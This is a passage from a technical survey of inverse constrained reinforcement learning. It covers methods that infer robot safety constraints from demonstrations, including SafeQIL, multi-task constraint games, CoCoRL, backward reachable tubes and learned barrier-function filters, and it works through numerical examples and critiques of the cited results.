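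These probabilities depend on the prior. If each ban has a prior probability of 10% instead of 50%, ten demonstrations raise the probability of a ban on the long route to only 72%. Liu and colleagues report that the original method starts from an uninformative prior, which does little to discourage needless bans.

Papadimitriou and colleagues report that their method infers constraints more accurately and produces safer policies than earlier methods. Liu and colleagues say it was tested mainly in discrete state spaces, and they consider extending it to continuous ones an open problem. To save computation, a hierarchical version infers constraints separately in parts of the domain and then combines them.

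Another way to save computation is to ask people for rankings. The sampler that Papadimitriou and Brown describe does not need a new policy at each step, according to *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a Berkeley dissertation on this group of methods. Someone sorts the demonstrations into better and worse groups, and the learner looks for penalties that explain the sorting. Each trajectory gets a score u, its average reward per step after penalties, multiplied by a rationality parameter. The model gives a trajectory i from the better group a probability of

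exp(uᵢ − m) / (exp(uᵢ − m) + exp(uⱼ))

of being preferred to a trajectory j from the worse group, where m is a margin by which it should win. If someone puts the five drivers who crossed the line in the worse group, even though they saved time, crossing must carry a penalty that outweighs the time saved. With several groups, the learner can also distinguish minor violations from serious ones. The price is that someone must already be able to recognise the violations.

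### Random outcomes and missing data

A learner can be unsure about a constraint for two reasons. One is randomness in the demonstrations, called aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a car may skid on ice and cross the line, and more recordings will not make skids predictable. The other is missing data, called epistemic uncertainty. If the learner has no recordings of a particular bend, recording that bend would help.

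Xu and Liu (2024) treat the two separately. For randomness, according to the summary in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), they learn the whole distribution of future costs instead of only its average, and use it to set risk-sensitive constraints. For example, an action that always costs 0.1 has the same average cost as one that costs 10 once in a hundred times and otherwise nothing. A budget on the average treats them alike, while a limit on the worst outcomes can rule out the second.

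For missing data, they train a network whose connections can be switched off at random, which yields many slightly different versions of the learned constraint. Liu and colleagues give the measure of epistemic uncertainty as

H(average prediction) − average H(each version's prediction),

where H is entropy. Suppose every version gives a trajectory a 50% chance of being permitted. Both terms are then one bit, and the difference is zero: the versions agree that the matter is a coin toss. If half the versions are certain that the trajectory is permitted and half are certain that it is forbidden, the first term is still one bit but the second is zero. The difference of one bit comes entirely from disagreement, which more data could settle.

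To reduce that disagreement, Xu and Liu recombine steps from the existing data into new trajectories, adding some to the expert's demonstrations and others to the learner's own runs. Liu and colleagues argue that the larger dataset describes permitted and forbidden behaviour more accurately. It can make the network's predictions smoother and more consistent, but it contains no new observations of the expert. If the generated labels are wrong, the versions of the network may all learn the same mistake.

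### A constraint at a requested confidence level

Many engineers want a usable constraint and some assurance that it is strict enough. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) let the user specify a confidence level along with the demonstrations. Their method aims to return a constraint that, with the specified confidence, is at least as restrictive as the true one.

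Subramanian and colleagues build on the benchmark's "distribution" method, which describes each step's rating, between 0 and 1, by a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. The average rating is a/(a + b), and the distribution narrows as a and b grow. Subramanian and colleagues use a Beta distribution for whole trajectories instead of single steps, and replace the average with a low quantile.

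Suppose two trajectories both have an average rating of 0.9, one with parameters 9 and 1 and the other with 90 and 10. At 95% confidence, the learner uses the value that the rating has a 95% chance of exceeding, which is 0.72 for the first trajectory and 0.85 for the second. When average ratings are equal, the learner therefore assigns a lower value to the trajectory whose rating is more uncertain.

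According to Liu and colleagues, the network produces larger parameters as the number of demonstrations grows, so the constraint can become less strict without losing confidence. An engineer can use this to decide when to stop collecting data. If a policy trained under the 95% constraint gets too little reward, the engineer gathers more demonstrations and tries again. The test has to include reward because a constraint that forbids everything satisfies any confidence level.

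The stated confidence is only as reliable as the model that produces it. Forty near-identical demonstrations contain much less information than forty varied ones, so a network that bases its confidence mainly on the number of demonstrations could become overconfident.

### SafeQIL: safety inside the value of each action

Papadopoulos and Vouros's algorithm, SafeQIL, learns a policy without producing an explicit constraint. Malik and colleagues multiply the ratings of all the steps in a trajectory. Papadopoulos and Vouros object that one doubtful step can then make everything that follows count as unsafe, so the agent has little reason to return to safety. A high reward can also make a trajectory attractive even though the learner is unsure about several of its steps.

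SafeQIL trains a network to estimate the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations and not from the agent's own runs. It then replaces the known reward by

φ(s) · r(s, a) + (1 − φ(s)) · log φ(s).

With a known reward of 1, a familiar state with φ = 0.9 yields 0.89, and an unfamiliar one with φ = 0.1 yields −1.97. An action's Q-value is the expected total of these amounts from that point on, so an action that leads back to familiar states has a higher Q-value than one that leads further away from them.

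A second term limits optimism about unfamiliar states. It pushes a Q-value down whenever it exceeds the estimated value at the closest demonstrated state. (The published formula selects the state with the smallest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one. The surrounding text makes clear that the closest is intended.)

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested this on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robots with built-in safety costs. The robots had to reach goals among obstacles, circle within boundaries, press buttons and push an object. For each task, a person recorded 40 demonstrations with a keyboard. The table gives the average reward, with the average safety cost in brackets, over three training runs. "Distribution" is again the benchmark's method, "imitation" learns its whole reward from the demonstrations, and "unconstrained" maximises only the known reward.

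| Task | SafeQIL | Distribution | Imitation | Unconstrained | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 5.3 (34) | 21.9 (63) | 7.2 (45) | 27.5 (49) | 11.4 (0) |
| Circle | 27.1 (29) | 26.3 (5) | 11.9 (34) | 58.8 (392) | 24.3 (0) |
| Button | −3.8 (70) | −14.1 (35) | 0.1 (98) | 19.5 (299) | 14.1 (0) |
| Push | −0.6 (57) | −9.1 (56) | 0.8 (88) | 1.5 (245) | 7.5 (0) |

SafeQIL had a lower average cost than imitation on every task. It also had a lower average cost than the method of Malik and colleagues under both groups of settings tested, although one came close on the circle task. The distribution method, however, had a clearly lower cost than SafeQIL on the circle task, a lower average cost on the button task and nearly the same cost on the push task. These results do not support Papadopoulos and Vouros's conclusion that SafeQIL consistently reduces costs compared with explicit constraint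 inference. SafeQIL did have a higher average reward than the distribution method on the button and push tasks, but it was negative on both. Some of the differences are uncertain because there were only three runs. For example, SafeQIL's cost of 70 on the button task has a standard deviation of 73.

The human's cost was zero, and only the distribution method on the circle task came close to that while earning a similar reward. Because the human never broke a rule, these tests measure learning from a few clean demonstrations, not learning from demonstrators who sometimes break the rule. SafeQIL may be poorly suited to such demonstrators because it treats resemblance to the demonstrations as evidence of safety and has no separate way to identify a demonstrated violation as a mistake.

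Papadopoulos and Vouros also tested the goal and push tasks with 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations instead of the original 40. Nearly every method generally got worse. They suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted over several days of recording, so that similar situations came with conflicting actions. They did not test this explanation, and the cause may instead be that settings tuned on 40 demonstrations did not suit larger datasets. If drift is the cause, any learner whose confidence rises with the number of demonstrations would grow more confident as its data became less consistent.

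## One constraint shared by many tasks

More demonstrations of the same task mostly cover the same places. A kitchen robot that learns only from people making toast never sees anyone open the dishwasher. If it forbids everything those people didn't do, its rule fits their behaviour perfectly, but it can't wash the dishes. Demonstrations of dishwashing would help, because people washing dishes also avoid breaking plates but have reasons to use other parts of the kitchen. In 2018, Chou and colleagues posed the problem of learning one constraint from several tasks.

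### A game with one constraint and many policies

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat the problem as a game between a player who chooses policies and a player who chooses the constraint. They assume that the reward of each task is known. For a single task, their algorithm alternates between two steps:

- Policy step: find the policy with the highest reward among those that cost no more than the expert under the current constraint.
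- Constraint step: choose the cost function c that best separates the expert from all the policies found so far, by maximising Σⱼ [J(πⱼ, c) − J(π_E, c)] − R(c).

Here J(π, c) is the expected total cost of policy π, and the regulariser R(c) keeps the constraint from swinging between extremes from one round to the next.

The policy step finds a policy for each task, and the constraint step sums the differences over all tasks to choose a single cost function c. The learner considers only cost functions under which every expert has a total cost of at most zero, and it gives every new policy a budget of zero. This budget does not always rule out positive costs, because negative costs can offset them.

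Suppose a building has three corridors, and only A is off limits. In task 1, the expert always takes B, while the learner's policy takes A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. In task 2, the expert always takes C, while the learner's policy takes A 70% of the time, B 10% and C 20%. The table shows how much more often the learner uses each corridor than the expert does.

| Corridor | Task 1 | Task 2 | Total |
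|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.7 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| B | −0.8 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| C | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

Task 1 alone gives reason to penalize both A and C in the constraint step. With both tasks, only A has a positive total. A corridor that neither expert needed would still appear to be forbidden.

### What the guarantee covers

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints found over the rounds leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and whose true cost exceeds the expert's by at most ε̄T. T is the number of steps in an episode, and ε̄ measures how much worse the chosen constraints scored, on average, than the best single constraint in hindsight. Standard algorithms for the constraint step bring ε̄ toward zero as the rounds continue.

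The proof relies on the true constraint being one of the candidates. If the learner's policies kept violating it, choosing it would have given a high score in the constraint step. But each policy obeyed the constraint in force at the time, so the chosen constraints scored zero or less. A small ε̄ therefore limits how much the policies can violate the true constraint. The expert has to be safe but need not be optimal. The proof also assumes that the learner solves each constrained problem exactly and knows the expert's exact average costs.

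The guarantee for new tasks assumes that tasks come at random from a fixed distribution. With enough tasks, the agent's average true cost on new tasks exceeds the experts' by at most ε̄T + 3εT, and its average reward falls short of theirs by at most 2εT. An agent can meet these averages and still be unsafe on a rare task. The guarantee also requires many tasks. With 1,000 candidate constraints, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the reward half of the proof requires about 530 tasks, and the other half requires more.

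Recovering the constraint exactly is harder still. Kim and colleagues give a condition that requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, all using the whole budget. A 10 × 10 grid with four actions would need 400 experts. They claim in a lemma that these experts determine the cost function up to its scale. This is slightly too strong, because a constant cost function gives every policy the same cost and so also satisfies the lemma's equations. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery the wrong goal anyway, because an agent only needs correct costs in places it might visit during a new task.

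### An ant and a maze

They first tested the single-task version on a simulated ant, which had to stay below a speed limit or on one side of a line. The learner knew the form of the constraint and had 20 expert trajectories. After ten rounds, its error was 0.006 for the speed limit of 0.75 and less than 0.001 for the slope of the line.

An appendix to *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* compares these results with those of an adapted version of Chou and colleagues' method, which had errors of 0.246 and 0.311. The comparison does not directly test the original method, because the adapted version trained a policy to find higher-reward behaviour instead of sampling whole trajectories, which was impractical at 1,000 steps. When Kim and colleagues added noise to the expert's actions, their learner no longer recovered the constraints exactly, but its policies still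 got more reward than the noisy expert and were about as safe.

The multi-task test used a 10 × 10 maze with walls that the ant could walk through at a penalty of 1 per step. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal in the rightmost column. A neural network trained on one task correctly marked all 36 wall cells as walls, but it also marked 15 open cells as walls, including seven of the ten goals. The network trained on all ten tasks marked every cell correctly.

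Combining ten separately trained networks did not work. Averaging their outputs left 16 false wall cells, and taking the maximum left 33 and blocked every goal. Kim and colleagues did not report the minimum, the more natural choice, which would forbid a cell only if all ten networks did. They gave the learner demonstrations of all ten tasks, so the experiment shows that varied tasks can reveal the walls but does not measure performance on an unseen task.

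### Certifying safe policies without knowing the rewards

People seldom state the reward behind their behaviour. Two drivers may obey the same rules while one wants to arrive quickly and the other wants a smooth ride. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, a method that learns constraints from demonstrations known to be safe, without knowing the demonstrators' rewards.

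CoCoRL describes each policy π by its feature expectation f(π), the average discounted total of each feature. It assumes that every unknown cost is a weighted sum of these features, so each constraint has the form φ · f(π) ≤ ξ, where the weights φ and budget ξ are unknown. The theorem guarantees that a policy is safe if its feature expectation lies in the convex hull of the demonstrations, meaning that it is a weighted average of their feature expectations with non-negative weights that add up to one.

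The proof takes one line. If f(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ f(πᵢ), then

φ · f(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ (φ · f(πᵢ)) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ ξ = ξ.

If several costs are all within the budget, their average is too. This holds for any number of constraints at once.

Suppose the two features are time spent close to other cars and time spent at high speed, and three safe drivers have feature expectations (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2). A new policy at (0.3, 0.3) is safe because it is the equally weighted average of the three. A policy at (0.5, 0.5) lies outside the hull, because combining the three to reach it requires a weight of −1/3 on the first driver. It may still be safe, depending on the true rule. If the two features may add up to at most 1, the policy satisfies the rule, but if the limit is 0.8, it doesn't. All three drivers satisfy both rules, so their behaviour doesn't show which one is true. Lindner and colleagues prove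 that the hull is the largest set that anyone can certify as safe without further assumptions.

The hull also excludes (0, 0), which represents a driver who never speeds and never gets close to another car. CoCoRL does not assume that less of a feature is safer, since a road might have a minimum speed.

To use the hull, the learner converts it into linear constraints. Calling the features x and y, the triangle in the example becomes

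x + y ≤ 0.8, y ≤ 5x − 0.4 and x ≤ 5y − 0.4.

A standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning can then maximise any new reward within these limits.

Kim and colleagues object that such a learner only replays earlier behaviour and may do badly on a new task. They are largely right if the new reward is a weighted sum of the same features, because the highest reward in the hull is then always found at a corner, and every corner is a demonstration. The hull offers more than replay when the reward has some other form or the environment changes.

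Covering the safe set also takes many demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators are optimal and all rewards are weighted sums of the features, the loss from staying inside the hull disappears as demonstrations are added. For a true safe set with ten corners, their bound requires 459 demonstrated policies for a 90% chance of no loss. They prove a similar result for noisy demonstrators, but that bound gets worse as the demonstrators become more rational, so it is probably a poor guide to how much data is needed in practice.

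Each demonstration here is a whole policy, and the learner has to estimate that policy's averages from recordings. For the three drivers, with one true constraint, a discount factor of 0.9, an allowed error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the published bound comes to about 4,100 recordings per driver.

### Grids and a road junction

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on 10 × 10 grids with 20 possible goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. Over 100 random grids, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, and its reward approached the highest a safe policy could achieve as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the three reward-inference methods they tried learned safe policies, including one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards. An idealised imitator that picked the best demonstrated policy did exactly as well as CoCoRL, even with new goals,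 and became unsafe only when the grid's dynamics changed.

The second test was a simulated four-way junction, with demonstrations from trained controllers. CoCoRL again returned safe policies, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards. When the hull was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car stood still before the junction. This accounts for some of the safety seen with few demonstrations. The reward-inference policies usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars.

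In one version, every demonstration turned left or right, and the new task was to go straight. CoCoRL did much better than the imitator, which had no suitable policy to copy. Taken literally, the theorem does not guarantee that going straight is safe, because the feature for going straight is zero in every demonstration. The implemented algorithm presumably leaves that feature unconstrained, which is reasonable only if no safety rule depends on it.

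### Why one penalty may not fit two tasks

Lindner and colleagues also argue that reward inference cannot guarantee safety in such problems. In the earlier example, with a shortcut worth 10 and a detour worth 9, the best policy within the budget takes the shortcut in one run out of ten. Any reward that makes this mixture optimal also makes "always take the shortcut" optimal, which uses ten times the budget. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained MDP may not.

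Suppose the shortcut is worth 12 in a second task, everything else stays the same, and the expert again takes it in one run out of ten. A penalty on the shortcut explains this behavior only if it is exactly 1 in the first task and exactly 3 in the second, so no shared penalty explains both.

Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by learning one cost function but giving each task its own multiplier, which are 1 and 3 in this example. With a single task, the learner can absorb the multiplier into the cost, as Hugessen and colleagues showed, but one cost function can't absorb two different multipliers. This problem arises with soft constraints. If the shortcut were off limits, any shared penalty above 3 would explain both experts' behavior, though it might still be too small for a third task.

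### What a binding constraint hides

In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the constraints and infers the reward. They add a bonus for randomness, as the maximum-entropy model does, so each reward has a single optimal policy. This removes Lindner and colleagues' first objection, at least in the original setting. A reward with a suitable penalty then reproduces the constrained expert exactly, but it may not do so after the constraint or the environment changes.

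Their example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. Without a constraint, the expert would choose the better action 88% of the time. The constraint caps that action at 75%, so the expert chooses it 75% of the time. A learner that ignores the cap infers that the rewards differ by about 1.1. A learner that accounts for the cap can infer only that they differ by at least 1.1, because any larger difference would produce the same behaviour. If the cap is removed, the first learner wrongly predicts that the expert will still choose the better action 75% of the time, while the second can predict only that the share will be at least 75%.

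Potential shaping is a second source of ambiguity in rewards. Suppose the agent receives a bonus η(s) in each state and loses the discounted bonus of the next state. Over an unlimited horizon, these amounts cancel except for the bonus in the starting state, which the agent cannot affect, so the extra reward does not change the best policy. The cancellation can fail if the learned reward includes an average of the next state's bonus and the transition probabilities used to compute that average later change.

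Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with a randomness bonus of this kind, a learned reward is guaranteed to work for all nearby transition probabilities and all constraint budgets only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. Unless there is only one state, demonstrations in one environment cannot determine an unrestricted reward that precisely. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features can solve the problem, provided that the features cannot reproduce either potential shaping or the safety costs. An engineer who knows the transition probabilities can check this condition with a matrix calculation.

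### Splitting a reward into a task and a constraint

The choice of features matters even more when the learner knows neither the reward nor the constraint. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, assume that the expert's total reward is the sum of a task reward and a residual, which they treat as the constraint. Their method first infers the total by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Using only features that someone has chosen, it then looks for the task reward whose policy comes closest to the expert's, and subtracts that reward from the total to get the residual.

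For a new task, the method discards the old task reward and keeps the residual as a cost. It sets the limit at the highest cost of any step in the demonstrations, so every demonstrated step is allowed.

In the main simulated test, a robot had to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15°. The task features described only the positions of the tray and the goal. After 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, Jang and colleagues tested their method in 6,000 environments with different positions and objects. It succeeded in up to 89.1% of them and outperformed the next-best method, by Malik and colleagues, by up to 72%. In a separate reaching task, the residual learned by Jang and colleagues' method was almost uncorrelated with the true task reward, while the other methods' constraints still contained much of the old task.

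Jang and colleagues also used a real Panda robot arm, which has seven joints. The arm learned to carry a bar from 16 demonstrations and then carried a T-shaped object it had not handled before. In another test, it moved a ball along new curved walls, using a policy trained in simulation. Both tests succeeded, but they report no success rates for the real robot, and the demonstrations came from trained policies instead of people.

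The quality of the split depends on the task features. If the expert also liked to keep the tray near a window, positions relative to the goal could not express this preference, so it would end up in the residual. The robot would then treat it as a safety rule in every later task. If the task features included the object's tilt, the real constraint could instead be learned as part of the task reward and discarded with it.

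### Experts with different preferences

Recordings of many experts often lack labels for what each one wanted. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the experts fall into a known number of types, each with its own weights on shared features, and that all types obey the same hard constraints.

Their method, MOCI, first estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each type. It then adjusts each type's weights to fit the trajectories that probably belong to it. Next, it adds forbidden cells greedily, as Scobee and Sastry did, choosing those that most increase the likelihood of the whole mixed dataset. It then repeats these steps.

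The demonstrations were 20 unlabelled walks across a grid, ten by an expert who liked grass and ten by one who liked rocks. Both had to avoid water. On a 5 × 5 grid, MOCI's mean squared error was 0.027, equivalent to less than one wrong cell out of 25. The error was 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for Malik and colleagues' method.

Modelling two types of expert explains little of this advantage. When Shah and colleagues reran MOCI with only one type on the same kind of mixed data, its average error over 50 datasets was 0.0267, against 0.0233 with two. More of the advantage may come from learning the reward, which the other two methods assume is known. MOCI also gave water a negative weight in both experts' preferences while marking it as forbidden, so it did not cleanly separate preferences from constraints.

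Even with two types of expert, MOCI still marked some ordinary cells as forbidden because neither the grass-lover nor the rock-lover had visited them. Both walked from the same start to the same goal, so their different tastes took them to only a few more cells than one expert would have visited.

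## Moving a learned constraint to a robot with different dynamics

In most of these experiments, the agent that used the learned constraint had the same body as the expert. An engineer may want to learn a constraint from one robot's demonstrations and use it on another. This seems reasonable because many constraints belong to the environment, such as a speed limit that applies to every vehicle on a road. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Malik and colleagues, makes this argument and reports that constraints learned from one simulated body could guide agents with different bodies and rewards.

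### An ant's wall on two other robots

The constraint learned from the simulated ant, which had to stay above −3, was given to two new agents. One was the same ant with two of its legs disabled, and the other was a point robot rewarded for circling counter-clockwise at a distance of 10 from the origin. A full circle of that size crosses the forbidden region.

The point robot has no legs, so its state lacks most of the variables in the ant's state. Malik and colleagues therefore trained a new constraint network for this robot on the ant's horizontal position alone. Each new agent then learned its own policy by constrained reinforcement learning, while the constraint network stayed fixed.

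Over five training runs, both new agents reached expert-level reward with the constraints from the full method. With constraints from the plain classifier or the GAIL-based method, they also avoided violations but earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint, evidently because those constraints ruled out too much harmless behaviour.

The result is encouraging, but the forbidden region was a fixed part of the floor. These robots can probably stop close to its edge, which a heavy vehicle cannot do.

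### Where failure is already inevitable

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) ask what constraint a learner recovers when the robot takes time to stop. They distinguish the failure set, the states in which the robot has already broken the constraint, from the backward reachable tube, which also contains the states from which the robot can no longer be guaranteed to avoid failure.

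A car driving toward a wall at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate b, needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m, and one that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 20 m. The wall is the failure set for both cars. But at 15 m from the wall, the car with weaker brakes is already in its tube, since it will crash whatever the driver does, while the other car can still stop.

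A competent driver of the weaker car therefore never drives at 10 m/s within 20 m of the wall. Recordings of this driver cannot show whether the rule is "don't hit the wall" or "don't drive at 10 m/s within 20 m of it".

Qadri and colleagues prove this as a lemma: whatever the expert is trying to maximise, the best policies that avoid the failure set are also the best policies that avoid the tube. The proof has three steps:

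- A policy that enters the tube cannot be sure of staying out of the failure set. So any policy that avoids the failure set also avoids the tube.
- The failure set lies inside the tube. So any policy that avoids the tube also avoids the failure set.
- Both rules therefore permit exactly the same policies, and the best of these are the same under either rule.

The same argument applies to any set that contains the failure set and lies inside the tube, so safe demonstrations are consistent with a range of possible constraints.

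The proof's opening step, and therefore the lemma, applies only to experts who insist on staying safe against the worst possible disturbance, such as the strongest wind, for as long as the tube's definition requires. The tube is defined for that disturbance, so an expert who has met only light winds may have entered it and escaped. An expert may also enter it just before a recording ends, if nothing after that point counts.

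### What exact inference recovers

A theorem in the same paper identifies which of these possible constraints an idealised learner returns. The learner starts with no constraint and finds the policy that maximises reward plus causal entropy. Because of the entropy term, this policy has some chance of visiting every state. The learner then fits the best possible classifier to tell its own states from the expert's. The classifier gives each state s the score

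ĉ(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ measures how often each policy visits the state. If the learner visits a state twice as often as the expert, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the expert never visits it, the score is infinite, and the learner marks the state as unsafe.

The expert never visits the tube, so every state in it gets an infinite score. The theorem also requires the expert to act randomly enough to have some chance of visiting every state outside the tube. Those states then get finite scores, so the unsafe set is exactly the tube. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that such coverage is hard to guarantee in practice. With many tasks, the experts only need to cover the safe states collectively.

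This theorem depends mainly on coverage. Without it, the states with infinite scores are all the states the expert did not visit, which is the trivial answer that earlier methods tried to avoid. A learner that prefers small constraints might instead return the failure set, which explains the demonstrations equally well. The theorem therefore applies to only one kind of learner, unlike the lemma, which limits all of them.

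### Two simulated cars

To test whether a practical learner also finds the tube, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car's state was its position and heading. It moved forward at 0.6 by default, and its controls could change this speed by up to 1.5 in an agile version and 0.7 in a non-agile one. The same limits applied to its turning rate. Wind could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis.

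These numbers make the two tubes very different. The agile car can back away from the obstacle at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest diagonal wind (about 0.85). The non-agile car can back away at only 0.1, so it has to turn round before it can outrun that wind.

The experts were policies trained with full knowledge of the obstacle, on about 200 tasks with different starts and goals. The multi-task algorithm of Kim and colleagues learned one constraint for each version of the car from the experts' demonstrations. For comparison, Qadri and colleagues computed the true tubes with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability on a grid of 8 million states. This method treats the driver and the wind as opponents in a game and computes how close the car comes to the obstacle when both play optimally.

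The learned unsafe regions looked similar to the computed tubes, and the errors plausibly came from places that the 200 tasks did not cover. Qadri and colleagues also report accuracy, precision and recall over three training runs, but according to the chart's caption, these were measured against the true failure set, not the tube. If the caption is right, the evidence for a match with the tubes is mainly visual.

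Earlier experiments could easily have missed the difference between the tube and the failure set, because researchers often test constraint inference on agile robots. If a robot can stop or turn away almost instantly, its tube is hardly larger than the failure set, so a learner that recovers the tube appears to have recovered the failure set.

### What each direction of transfer costs

Qadri and colleagues analyse mathematically what happens when a robot uses a constraint learned from another robot. They assume that both robots follow the same equations of motion and differ only in the strength of their controls. They did not train either simulated car under the other's constraint.

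Moving a constraint from a weaker robot to a stronger one makes the new robot too cautious. In the braking example, a constraint learned from the weaker car keeps the stronger car at least 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, when 10 m would be enough. If a new task starts the stronger car 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the car violates the learned constraint from the start, so no policy can satisfy it.

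Moving a constraint from an agile robot to a weaker one is easier than the reverse. If the expert's robot is agile enough for its tube to equal the failure set, a weaker robot can use the learned constraint without loss. For a car approaching a wall, the learned constraint forbids only the wall itself, but a planner that accounts for the weaker car's brakes must start slowing it down 20 m away.

The braking example does not support their further claim that a constraint from a moderately agile robot would make a non-agile one too cautious. At 10 m/s, the stronger car's tube begins 10 m from the wall, and at lower speeds it begins closer. A weaker car that starts braking at 20 m stays outside this tube and comes to rest at the wall, so the borrowed constraint does not make it brake any earlier.

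The same is true whenever the stronger robot can do everything the weaker one can. The stronger robot can follow any path that keeps the weaker robot safe, so no state on that path is in the stronger robot's tube. The paper proves only that the weaker robot must avoid at least its own tube, but in this case it need not avoid anything more.

Yue and colleagues noted in 2025 that transfer to new environments remained "largely unexplored". Their theorem concerned constraints that stay safe when rewards and transitions change. This guarantee is compatible with this analysis because a stronger car that keeps 20 m away is safe but may lose reward.

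### Separating the rule from the robot

Qadri and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the dependence on dynamics. Both still appear to be untested.

One approach is to learn the constraint from features that do not depend on the robot's dynamics. Suppose the constraint on the weaker car can depend only on position. If its driver sometimes creeps up to the wall, the learner must permit those positions at any speed, so only the wall remains forbidden. If the driver never does this, the last few metres before the wall stay forbidden for lack of data. Leaving out speed would also prevent the learner from representing a real speed limit.

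Malik and colleagues based the point robot's constraint on position alone because the two robots had little else in common. They did not test whether this improved transfer. Zhang and colleagues fixed the form of the constraint in advance, and their program recovered a quadcopter's limit of 64 exactly and estimated a swimmer's limit of 0.04 as 0.048. They did not transfer these limits to other robots.

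The other suggestion is to learn a constraint from each of several robots and forbid only the states that all the constraints forbid. Every tube contains the failure set, so their intersection does too, and Qadri and colleagues expect it to approximate the failure set. For the two cars at 10 m/s, however, the intersection is the stronger car's tube, the last 10 m, and adding weaker cars would not shrink it.

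The intersection is more useful when the robots have different strengths, since a car that brakes well and a car that steers well can escape from different states. It equals the failure set only if, for each state outside that set, at least one robot can escape. It is also sensitive to errors, because a state is permitted if even one network wrongly classifies it as safe.

An observer who knows how the expert's robot keeps itself safe may be able to work backward from the robot's actions to the constraint. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, do this while watching other robots whose controllers correct unsafe actions. They prove that the inference converges under certain conditions and tested it in simulation and on four-legged robots. In the braking example, an observer who knows how hard the weaker car can brake and sees it brake fully from 10 m/s at 20 m can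 calculate where the wall is. The observer must assume that the constraint is a wall, because by the lemma, a ban on the tube itself would produce the same braking.

Recent work on safety across different robots also separates general rules from physical limits, although it does not infer constraints from demonstrations. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) suggests that rules such as avoiding people may transfer more easily than spatial constraints, which engineers must adapt to the new robot's shape, sensors and load. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) argues that robots must not share stopping distances, so it gives each robot its own safety module.

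*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) instead trains one model of the tube that takes the robot's body as an input. After training on four two-armed robots and five manipulation tasks, the model reduced the collision rate of a fifth robot without further training. Training on more robots improved transfer. So a learner may not have to remove the dynamics from a constraint if it can learn how the constraint changes with them.

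### Safety filters learned from demonstrations

For the robot that gave the demonstrations, the tube is more useful than the failure set. A controller given only the wall's location must plan ahead to determine when to brake, while one given the tube can check whether its current state is inside it. Qadri and colleagues compare learning the tube to learning a value function instead of a reward, since a value function makes good actions easier to find but is harder to transfer.

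Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use this idea to build safety filters. A control barrier function B gives each state a number that is positive in a safe region and negative outside it. The filter changes the robot's intended action as little as possible while requiring

dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may fall while the robot has room to spare, but it may not fall any further once it reaches zero.

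For the weaker car, a suitable B is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. With α(B) = B and a speed of 10 m/s, the filter lets the car hold its speed but not accelerate at 30 m from the wall. At 25 m it requires braking of at least 1.25 m/s², and at 20 m it requires the car's full 2.5 m/s².

A filter learned from the stronger car would be dangerous on the weaker one. At 15 m it would still indicate a 5 m margin, although the weaker car could no longer stop in time. A constraint learned from a stronger robot is safe to use on a weaker one only if the weaker robot plans with its own dynamics.

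Yang and Sibai assume that the learner knows the robot's dynamics and has a reference controller, which can do the task but ignores safety. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Run the reference controller with the current filter, and train a constraint network to tell the resulting states from the expert's.
2. Run the reference controller without the filter, and use the constraint network to label the states it visits as safe or unsafe.
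3. Train a second network on these labels to act as the barrier function, and use it as the new filter.

To save time, they usually trained the barrier only in the last round. In earlier rounds, they searched a grid of actions and, among those that did not violate the learned constraint, chose the one closest to the reference controller's.

The table gives collision and success rates in per cent. "Boundary" is ROCBF, an earlier method that treats states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. "True labels" is a barrier trained with correct safety labels.

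| Task | Boundary: collisions / successes | Inferred constraint: collisions / successes | True labels: collisions / successes |
|---|---|---|---|
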